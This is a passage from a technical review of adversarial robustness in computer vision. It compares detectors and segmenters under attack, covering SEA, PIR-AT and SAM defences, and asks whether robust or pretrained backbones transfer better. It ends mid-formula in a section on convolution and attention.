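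| Dataset and ℓ₂ budget | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
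| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

The constraint lowers clean accuracy by 22 points on PASCAL VOC and by 3 points or less on the two narrower tasks. LipSSD also resists the box attack far better than SSD, even though its box head is unconstrained. The protection must therefore come from the layers before that head, which fits Li and colleagues' emphasis on the backbone.

Combining the method with adversarial training does not always help. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD and SLipSSD with MTD and attacked both at a budget of 5. SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD on the two attacks that MTD uses in training, scoring 13.2 against 16.8 on the classification attack and 31.9 against 33.3 on the box attack. On four attacks not used in training, it did better than SSD by 2 to 15 points.

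None of these scores can be compared with those of Li and colleagues, who used ℓ∞ budgets. An SSD image has 300 by 300 pixels in three colours, so an ℓ₂ budget of 3 spread evenly allows a change of about 1.5/255 per value. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ₂ length of about 16, five times that budget. On the larger KITTI images, a budget of 1 spread evenly allows only 0.14/255. But an ℓ₂ attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer values, so neither kind of budget is stricter in every case. LipSSD's score of 65.3 on KITTI therefore does not mean it is more robust than a detector that scores 32.4 on COCO at 4/255. A fair comparison would attack both kinds of detector on the same images under both kinds of budget, but Lébé and colleagues did not include a detector with an adversarially pretrained backbone.

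LipSSD is also trained on the detection images alone, because ordinary pretrained weights do not satisfy the constraint. This may explain part of the loss on PASCAL VOC. Lébé and colleagues suggest pretraining a constrained backbone on ImageNet. One advantage over an adversarially trained backbone would be that fine-tuning could change the features at any learning rate without removing the bound, because the layers convert their weights into a form that satisfies the constraint every time they process an image.

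## Segmentation models and the value of a robust start

In Li and colleagues' detectors, much longer adversarial training could not make up for a standard backbone. Segmentation provides another test, because researchers have trained the same segmenters from standard and robust backbones for different lengths of time. The comparison requires a strong attack, but segmenters are harder to attack well than classifiers.

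### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

An attacker has to change one decision to fool a classifier. A segmenter makes a decision for every pixel, so a single perturbation has to change a hundred thousand or more decisions at once, and about a million for the street photograph. The obvious method is to sum the cross-entropy loss over all the pixels and run PGD on the total. For one pixel, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

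Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why this works badly. A pixel's influence on the next PGD step depends on the gradient of its loss with respect to its class scores. With K classes, the squared length of that gradient lies between

K/(K − 1) × (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both limits rise as p falls, so the pixels that are already most wrong have the most influence. With two classes, a pixel that the model still labels correctly, with p = 0.9, has a gradient of length 0.14, while a badly wrong pixel, with p = 0.001, has a gradient of length 1.41. The second pixel counts ten times as much, although the attacker gains nothing by making it more wrong. This doesn't weaken an attack on a classifier, which succeeds as soon as the classifier's one decision changes.

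### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three attacks, each with a loss that gives more weight to pixels the model still classifies correctly. One loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Its gradient shrinks to zero as p does. In the two-class example, the gradient under this loss has length 0.048 for the correct pixel and 0.005 for the wrong one, which gives the correct pixel about ten times as much weight.

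Another attack keeps cross-entropy but ignores every pixel that is already misclassified. This is simple, but an ignored pixel may return to its correct class. The remaining attack also ignores misclassified pixels, and it divides each other pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It is meant to lower mIoU, which an attacker cannot minimise one image at a time because the standard calculation pools the pixels of all test images. The attack instead lowers the share of each class's pixels that the model labels correctly, because a class's IoU can never exceed that share.

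Each attack takes 300 steps. The first 90 use twice the permitted budget, and the next 90 use one and a half times. The last 120 start from that result, cut back to the permitted budget. Croce and colleagues adopted this schedule because attacks that kept to the permitted budget throughout sometimes got stuck. SEA keeps the result of whichever of the three attacks does the most damage.

Croce and colleagues used SEA to test DDC-AT, an adversarially trained segmenter with a ResNet-50 backbone that its developers had reported as robust. An earlier attack, SegPGD, had already cast doubt on that robustness at a budget of 8/255. At 2/255, SegPGD left 3.9% of the pixels correct on PASCAL VOC, while SEA left 0.2%. The two attacks differ more on models that are actually robust. On the best-known model from Croce and colleagues' study, attacked at 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correct and SEA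 left 28.1%.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, confirmed the result with ten attacks, four of them from SEA's first version. They found the same fault in DDC-AT and its successor SegPGD-AT, which both train on batches that are half clean and half adversarial. Every model trained this way classified at most about 0.5% of pixels correctly under attack at 8/255. Training on adversarial images alone gave some robustness but sharply reduced performance on clean images, with mIoU on PASCAL VOC falling from about 69 to 24.

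### PIR-AT on PASCAL VOC

Those models all started from standard ImageNet weights. Croce and colleagues start from a robust backbone, give the head random weights and train the whole segmenter only on adversarial images, perturbed by up to 4/255. They call this PIR-AT, short for Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training. They generate the training images with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, because training with SEA's losses brought no improvement.

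The control models differ only in starting from a standard backbone. The table shows results on PASCAL VOC for a UPerNet head on a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, the percentage of pixels labelled correctly, followed by mIoU. The attacked scores are measured under SEA. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Starting backbone | Epochs | PGD steps in training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
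|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 50 | 2 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Standard | 300 | 2 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Standard | 50 | 5 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 50 | 5 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Standard | 300 | 5 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

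Longer training can largely replace the robust start. In the first two rows, with two PGD steps and 50 epochs, pixel accuracy at 4/255 is 2.6% from a standard backbone and 86.7% from a robust one. Training from the standard backbone for 300 epochs raises accuracy to 86.5%. With five steps, 300 epochs from a standard backbone match 50 from a robust one at 4/255 and nearly match them at 8/255.

On this dataset, the robust start mainly saves computation. Croce and colleagues put the saving at up to a factor of six. That is right for the last two rows, but the saving is smaller for a developer who needs only the robustness of the second row. Training with five PGD steps takes about twice as much computation as training with two, and with five steps, 50 epochs from a standard start also reach 86.7% at 4/255 and do considerably better at 8/255. All these figures leave out the computation for adversarial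 pretraining on ImageNet.

This differs from Li and colleagues' finding with detectors. The two studies used different tasks, heads and training settings, and neither study explains the difference. Croce and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a robust-start model trained for 300 epochs, so a robust start might regain its advantage with longer training.

SEA relies on gradients, so a model with uninformative gradients could seem robust when it isn't. To check for this, Croce and colleagues computed attacks on two less robust ADE20K models and applied them to a PIR-AT model of the same design. At 4/255, these transferred attacks lowered its pixel accuracy from 69.1% to 68.8% in one case and 66.3% in the other, while SEA lowered it to 55.3%. If the PIR-AT model's gradients were uninformative, the transferred attacks should have lowered accuracy more than SEA did.

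### ADE20K

ADE20K is a harder test, with 150 classes and a background class. Croce and colleagues trained two designs on it. The second, Segmenter, has a transformer head on ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

| Design | Starting backbone | Epochs | PGD steps in training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Standard | 128 | 2 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
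| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 128 | 2 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 | 5.9 / 1.9 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Standard | 128 | 5 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 32 | 5 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 128 | 5 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| Segmenter, ViT-S | Standard | 128 | 5 | 67.7 / 26.8 | 49.0 / 11.1 | 25.1 / 3.1 |
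| Segmenter, ViT-S | Robust | 32 | 5 | 68.1 / 26.0 | 55.5 / 14.2 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Segmenter, ViT-S | Robust | 128 | 5 | 69.1 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |

With five steps and 128 epochs, UPerNet scores 17.2 mIoU at 4/255 from a robust start and 12.8 from a standard one. The robust start is already ahead after a quarter of the training. It may lead to better final results on ADE20K, or it may only reach the same results sooner. On PASCAL VOC, the robust start led by 5.9 points of mIoU after 50 epochs with five steps, but the lead disappeared when the model with the standard start trained six times as long. No standard-start model on ADE20K trained for more than 128 epochs, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap there would also close.

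When training from the robust start was extended from 32 to 128 epochs, UPerNet gained 6.5 points of mIoU on clean images and 3.5 points at 4/255, but its pixel accuracy at 8/255 fell from 30.6% to 26.4%. Even the best PIR-AT version is far from safe, losing nearly half of its clean mIoU at 4/255. It also scores lower on clean images, with 31.7 mIoU compared with 41.1 for a UPerNet without adversarial training.

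A backbone's robustness on ImageNet is also only a rough guide to the robustness of a segmenter built on it. Under perturbations of 4/255, the robust ConvNeXt-T classifies 49.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 44.4% for the robust ViT-S. But at 8/255, Segmenter with ViT-S labels a third of pixels correctly, compared with about a quarter for UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, which has more than twice as many weights. The two models also use different heads, so the comparison does not show whether the backbone or the head is responsible.

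### Small objects and unfinished attacks

The usual mIoU can hide the loss of small objects, because it adds up each class's pixels across all test images before computing that class's IoU. Suppose one photograph shows a pedestrian who covers 99,000 pixels and another shows one who covers 1,000. If an attack erases the second pedestrian and leaves the first intact, the pooled IoU for "person" is 0.99, while the average of the two photographs' IoUs is 0.5.

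Halmosi and colleagues calculated both versions of mIoU for the PIR-AT model with ConvNeXt-T on PASCAL VOC. Under their ten attacks at 8/255, the pooled mIoU fell from 72.1 to 32.8, and the average over images fell from 74.1 to 13.2. In their example pictures, the attacked model missed small birds completely but still segmented most of a large one. A car that relied on such a model might detect a nearby pedestrian but miss one farther down the road.

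Pixel accuracy is also misleading. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC's validation images, so a program that labelled everything as background would score higher than the 71.7% accuracy of Croce and colleagues' model at 8/255. The model is much better than such a program, which would have an mIoU below 4, but accuracy alone does not show this. Halmosi and colleagues found that accuracy on foreground pixels only fell from 86.4% to 53.0%.

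Some later work uses weaker attacks. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, train segmenters with an attack that starts with the pixels the model is least sure of. It first changes only correctly classified pixels with a confidence below 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two, so the attack spreads to more stable regions. With a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC, their DeepLabV3 model scores 71.5 mIoU on clean images, compared with 65.8 for the same model trained with ordinary PGD.

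At 8/255, the new model scores 39.9 under 10 steps of PGD and 26.6 under 20. Since doubling the steps cuts the score by a third, a longer attack would probably lower it further, and SEA takes 900 steps in all. Song and colleagues' training also combines the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, much like the training on half-clean batches that failed Halmosi and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues did not try a robust backbone, so their results do not show whether the new attack would improve PIR-AT.

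### A robust backbone without adversarial training of the segmenter

PIR-AT trains every segmenter adversarially, so it does not show how much robustness comes from the backbone alone. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) mainly examines whether people can interpret the gradients of robust segmenters, but it also includes a fully convolutional segmenter with a robust ResNet-50 backbone, pretrained with an ℓ₂ budget of 3. Sandoval-Segura then fine-tuned the segmenter's classification layers on clean images. The next table compares this segmenter with two others of the same design, again by pixel accuracy and mIoU, under PGD at about 8/255.

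| ResNet-50 segmenter | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backbone, ordinary training | 91.4 / 60.5 | 20.5 / 2.0 |
| Robust backbone, ordinary training of the classifier | 82.1 / 19.0 | 68.4 / 7.9 |
| Adversarial training of the whole segmenter | 88.2 / 32.2 | 80.4 / 15.5 |

Under attack, the segmenter with only a robust backbone keeps 42% of its clean mIoU, compared with 48% for the adversarially trained one and 3% for the standard one. This suggests that the backbone passes on some robustness, as Awais and colleagues found with a detector whose robust backbone stayed mostly frozen.

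But the attack had only three steps, and DDC-AT showed that a weak test proves little. The pixel accuracies also overstate how well the models segment. A deeper model in the same study had a clean accuracy of 82.0% but an mIoU of only 6.8, so most of the pixels it labelled correctly must have been background. The segmenter with the robust backbone was trained on PASCAL VOC, while the other two were trained on COCO, which also supplied the test images. That may explain part of its low clean score. Nobody has reported how such a model performs under SEA.

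The choice among ordinary backbones seems to matter little. Çağatan and colleagues froze their eight ResNet-50s under a DeepLabV3+ head. On PASCAL VOC, the segmenters lost 73% to 78% of their mIoU under attack, and the backbones' ranking on ImageNet did not predict their ranking in segmentation. The researchers infer that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation modules. But, as with their detectors, the backbones may have been too similar in robustness for the choice to matter.

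### Segment Anything and other frozen encoders

Many newer segmentation models use a large pretrained encoder and keep it frozen. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest DINOv2 this way. With a segmentation head on PASCAL VOC, the encoder scored 79.3 mIoU on clean images and 10.5 under 50 steps of PGD at 3/255. Classification accuracy with the same encoder fell from 94.9% to zero.

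Belousov and colleagues argue that adversarial training takes too much compute for such encoders and does not fit the practice of leaving them frozen. That seems too strong, since Schlarmann and colleagues used little compute to make CLIP's encoder robust, without retraining the rest of LLaVA. Belousov and colleagues instead propose altering the image before it reaches the encoder. They reduce each colour to a few levels, spread the rounding errors to neighbouring pixels, and blur the result. With three levels, the segmenter scored 72.1 on clean images and 71.4 on the PGD images. A stronger attack, designed to survive such processing, lowered the score to 64.6.

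They report that the defence also held when the attacker knew about it and approximated its gradient. Croce and colleagues point out that stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers, so this result should be treated with some caution.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whichever object a user marks with a point or a box, and developers have built tracking, detection and medical systems on it. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) describes an attack that causes errors in three kinds of downstream model on five specialised datasets. The attack uses only SAM's encoder, so the attacker does not need to know the rest of the system.

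In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to repair the encoder by training only 512 numbers in a model with about 94 million weights. These numbers are the singular values of the encoder's last convolutional layers, the factors by which the layers stretch their input in particular directions. The directions themselves stay fixed. Training on attacked images from PASCAL VOC raised mIoU on attacked PASCAL VOC images from 6.4 to 35.0 at an attack budget of 16/255.

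The repair lowered SAM's clean score with box prompts from 87.1 to 80.9 on PASCAL VOC, and from 94.0 to 74.0 on images from SAM's own training set. Long and colleagues measured robustness on prepared sets of adversarial images and describe no attack computed against the repaired model. An attacker with the new weights could compute one, and the score of 35.0 doesn't measure how well the model would withstand it.

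## Do robust backbones improve accuracy on ordinary images?

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean images somewhat, as it did for LLaVA and SAM. A robust backbone could still be a better starting point for a new task, even for a developer who never expects an attack. This would be an exception to the well-supported rule that worse ImageNet classifiers usually make worse backbones, since robust backbones are worse at classifying ImageNet.

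### ImageNet accuracy as a guide

Much of the evidence for the rule comes from Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They reused each of 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, for 12 other classification tasks, such as recognising foods, car models and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 after full fine-tuning. It was only 0.55 when they trained the same architectures from random weights.

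They compared accuracies as log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a one-point gain is a bigger improvement when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 50% to 67%.

ImageNet accuracy correlated with the transfer performance of frozen features only when every network had the same training settings. Across publicly available weights, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the weak correlation to four settings, including label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and dropout (switching off random units during training). These changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but together they harmed frozen features about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. They mattered much less after fine-tuning. So even standard backbones with the same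 ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their features are.

### Standard and robust backbones on 12 tasks

Salman and colleagues changed the training more drastically. They took ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide, and trained each without attacks and with attacks at nine ℓ₂ budgets from 0.01 to 5. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% with standard training to 62.8% at a budget of 3. They then reused the networks for 12 classification tasks, 11 of them from Kornblith and colleagues' set. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, for the best standard and the best robust backbone on each task.

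| Task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
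| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

With frozen features, the robust backbones did at least as well as standard ones on every dataset and were 5 percentage points more accurate on average, although the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of that gain. After full fine-tuning, the average gain was about 0.75 points, and only CIFAR-100 gained more than 1.5. A small gain can still be worthwhile when accuracy is near 100%. On CIFAR-10, for example, the error rate fell from 2.3% to 1.3%.

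The table compares the best of many robust models with the best of only four standard ones, and the widest network strongly affects the result. Adversarial training at the smallest budget, 0.01, raised that network's frozen accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100. Spread evenly over an image, this budget would change each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. In the other three networks, the same budget changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by −1.6 to +2.5 points.

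Robustness is therefore unlikely to have caused the jump. Some unnoticed difference in training settings may have harmed the standard version's features without lowering its ImageNet score, as happened in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. Without the widest network, the gains with a frozen backbone shrink to less than a point on Food, Birdsnap and Caltech-256, and SUN397 shows a small loss. The CIFAR gains stay almost as large, and Cars and Aircraft still gain about 3 points each.

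### Detection and instance segmentation

Salman and colleagues also put ResNet-50 backbones into Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN and trained the complete models on clean images. The best robust backbone raised detection AP from 52.8 to 53.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 39.8 to 40.1 on COCO. In instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, mask AP on COCO rose from 36.9 to 37.1.

The COCO gains are only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.1. The VOC result compares one standard backbone with the best of 12 robust ones. The detection software's settings also suited a slightly different standard ResNet-50, which scored 0.07 AP higher on COCO detection than the best robust backbone. The choice between two standard ResNets therefore mattered as much here as robust pretraining did. Li and colleagues found much larger gains on clean images from robust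 backbones, but their detectors were also adversarially trained.

### Fine detail and the size of the budget

Whether a robust backbone improves accuracy depends on its budget ε, the size of the image changes it was trained to resist. Budgets of 1 to 3 worked best on the CIFAR datasets, while most other tasks did best with budgets about a tenth as large. Salman and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore details smaller than ε. Suppose two classes differ in a single pixel, by an amount δ. A standard network can separate them however small δ is, but a robust network cannot if δ is smaller than ε.

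Telling similar breeds of dog apart may depend on such small differences. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging one to ImageNet's 224 pixels spreads each original pixel over about 49 new ones, which makes the differences between classes larger. To test this idea, the researchers shrank every dataset's images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The next table gives accuracy in percent for a frozen ResNet-50.

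| Task | Standard, original images | Budget 3, original images | Standard, shrunk images | Budget 3, shrunk images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.2 | 75.4 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |

The robust ResNet-50 did worse than the standard one on nine of the 12 tasks with the original images, but better on all 12 with the shrunk images. Resolution clearly matters. The single-pixel example explains why a robust backbone does worse on fine detail, but not why one does better on coarse images, where a standard network should be able to separate the classes just as well.

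The robust backbone may tolerate blur better. Shrinking the pet photographs lowered the standard backbone's accuracy by 37 points and the robust one's by 13. Full fine-tuning, which lets a standard backbone adapt to blurred images, reduced the robust backbone's average advantage on the shrunk datasets from 13 points to 1.4. If this is the main reason, the large CIFAR gains reflect better handling of enlarged, blurry images more than generally better features.

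### Texture, human perception and regularisation

Another possibility is that adversarial training helps by making a network rely less on texture. Salman and colleagues compared their robust backbones with ones trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with randomised textures. The robust backbones transferred better to every dataset tested, so reduced reliance on texture cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of the explanation, because the robust backbones also beat standard ones on the stylised images.

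The researchers also favored the idea that robust features are closer to those that people use, since an image reconstructed from robust features looks much like the original. They did not test whether this causes the better transfer. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity to human perception more directly. It compared people's judgments of which of two images was closer to a reference image with the match indicated by an encoder's features. For the larger CLIP encoder that LLaVA-style models use, agreement rose from 81.7% to 87.2% after adversarial fine-tuning with FARE. DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, improved only from 90.2% to 90.9%.

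The FARE encoder agreed more closely with people than the original CLIP encoder did, but it classified images less accurately. In *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), FARE without further training scored 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for the original, and 43.9% on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, compared with 68.9%. These tests match images to class names, so a newly trained linear head might lose less accuracy. The results are still evidence against the idea that more human-like features are enough to raise accuracy.

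Salman and colleagues hypothesize that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness while lowering accuracy. They adversarially trained six more architectures with a budget of 3 and fine-tuned them. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these networks, compared with 79% among the standard versions. The older rule that ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer therefore still holds when robustness is held constant. The claim that robustness helps transfer had less support outside CIFAR, since all six robust networks scored below their standard versions on the pet photographs.

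*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) attributes the gains to regularisation, meaning any constraint on what the feature extractor can learn, including adversarial training. The paper proves that stronger regularisation improves relative transferability, which compares performance on the new domain with performance on the original one. It also reports cases in which more robust models transferred worse. Kornblith and colleagues' results show that regularisation does not reliably improve frozen features. This is consistent with the theorem, because a regularised backbone can lose less accuracy between domains and still be less accurate on the new one.

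### Training without any pretrained backbone

An earlier result helps explain the small gains on COCO. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained Mask R-CNN on COCO from random weights. They replaced the usual frozen batch normalisation with a method that needs no averages from ImageNet, and they trained for longer than usual.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, the detector trained from scratch scored 36.8 AP after 180,000 training steps, compared with 40.3 for the one pretrained on ImageNet. After 540,000 steps, the detector trained from scratch scored 41.3 and the pretrained one scored 41.1. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, the detector trained from scratch was one point better. It had still processed fewer images in total, because pretraining alone takes about a hundred passes through ImageNet.

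He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO images, choosing the training settings to suit the pretrained model.

| COCO training images | From scratch, AP | ImageNet pretraining, AP |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining started to matter when the training set shrank to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. It also mattered on PASCAL VOC, where the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the detector trained from scratch scored 77.6, despite training for eight times as many steps. VOC has about 15,000 training images, but they average only 2.3 objects each, compared with about 7 in COCO.

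If a model trained from random weights can match a pretrained one on COCO, one pretrained backbone has little room to beat another there. VOC leaves more room, and the robust backbone gained more on it, but one comparison on each dataset is weak evidence for a pattern. Pretraining also adds little on some classification datasets. The best network in Kornblith and colleagues' tests reached 92.7% on Cars from random weights and 93.3% after fine-tuning, and on Aircraft the scores were 88.8% and 89.0%. A developer with enough labelled images can therefore avoid inheriting anything from a public backbone by training from random weights, though this takes longer. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) tries to shorten the training by pretraining on the detection images themselves.

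### What pretraining adds besides accuracy

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted that networks trained from scratch could be as accurate as pretrained ones, but argued that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They pretrained networks on ImageNet images shrunk to the size of the downstream images, fine-tuned them, and compared them with networks trained from scratch.

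| Measure | CIFAR-10, scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 87.3% | 87.1% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| Average error with wrong training labels | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Calibration error | 6.4% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |

The first two rows support their argument best, since clean accuracy is the same and robustness is about 10 points higher. But that pretraining was adversarial, and the researchers found that pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness, so the rows support using robust backbones rather than pretraining in general.

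The other two rows concern ordinary pretraining. For the third row, Hendrycks et al. replaced from 0% to 100% of the training labels with random ones and averaged the error over that range. Longer training, the remedy proposed by He et al., increases the error here because the network eventually memorises the wrong labels. A pretrained network needs only a few passes through the data, which probably explains part of its advantage.

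A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images for which it reports 80% confidence. The table gives the root mean square of the gap between the two, √E[(P(correct | c) − c)²], where c is the reported confidence. Pretraining at least halved this error on all three datasets tested, including Tiny ImageNet. Pretrained networks were also better at giving low confidence to kinds of images that were absent from training. All these tests used classifiers and small images, so they do not show that He and colleagues' detectors lost anything by starting from random weights.

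### Self-supervised and image-text backbones

Several of these findings need revision for current backbones. Frozen features were once a poor choice for detection, but *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on COCO using a frozen backbone pretrained without labels and a detector with 100 million weights. The detector was first trained on Objects365, a much larger detection dataset, so the backbone alone does not account for the result. The system's lead over others was largest on COCO-O, which contains the same kinds of object in sketches, cartoons and other unfamiliar styles. This agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that scores on ordinary images can hide the benefits of pretraining.

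Backbone rankings when frozen and after fine-tuning used to agree closely, but they no longer do so reliably. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compared two versions of the small ConvNeXt-T, one pretrained on ImageNet labels and one trained to reproduce DINOv3's features. On instance segmentation of aircraft in aerial images, the ImageNet version was better when frozen, but the DINOv3 version was better after full fine-tuning, with 84.5 mask AP to 82.9.

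*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent models tend to be underconfident on familiar images, whereas older ones were overconfident. As corruption gets worse, the recent models become less accurate, but their calibration error shrinks. For example, a model with 70% confidence and 85% accuracy becomes better calibrated if corruption lowers its accuracy to 72%. Good calibration under corruption may therefore be partly due to underconfidence on clean images, and doesn't prove that the model has detected the corruption.

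Large-scale pretraining does not guarantee robustness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), one type of blur cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 tolerated blur and compression well but failed under PGD attacks, as it did in the anomaly detector and the segmenter. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that pretraining did not produce substantial robustness unless it included attacks.

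Making an existing CLIP encoder robust generally lowers its clean accuracy, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also found across 13 classification datasets. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by training a CLIP model adversarially from the start, on about a billion image-text pairs. Their model scores 74.8% on ImageNet, close to the 76.6% of the best original CLIP, and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. It scores higher than that CLIP on sketches (68.3% vs. 61.0%) but much lower on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers (46.1% vs. 77.5%).

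The comparison favours the new model, which is larger and was trained on more data with improved captions. Wang and colleagues did not train the same model on the same data without attacks, so it is unknown how much adversarial pretraining at this scale reduces accuracy on ordinary images. They also did not repeat Salman and colleagues' test of training new heads on frozen features.

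## Convolutional networks and vision transformers as backbones

Swin-T lost little performance on corrupted images after full fine-tuning. Yamada and Otani attributed this to its architecture, which fine-tuning doesn't change. How sound this explanation is depends on which properties a backbone gets from convolution and which it gets from attention.

### What each design builds in

A convolutional layer applies a small filter k to its input X. In Gu's notation, the output at position (i, j) is

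H(i, j) = Σ X(c, i + p − 1, j + q − 1) · k(c, p, q)

where the sum runs over the input's channels c and the filter's positions (p, q). This formula builds in two preferences. One is locality: with a 3 by 3 filter, each output depends on only nine neighbouring positions. The other is weight sharing, since the layer uses the same k everywhere. If the pedestrian in the street photograph moves 32 pixels to the right, the matching patterns in the detector's four feature maps move by 8, 4, 2 and 1 positions, and the network does not have to learn the new position separately.

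A self-attention layer replaces the features xᵢ of each patch with a weighted average over all patches:

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ)

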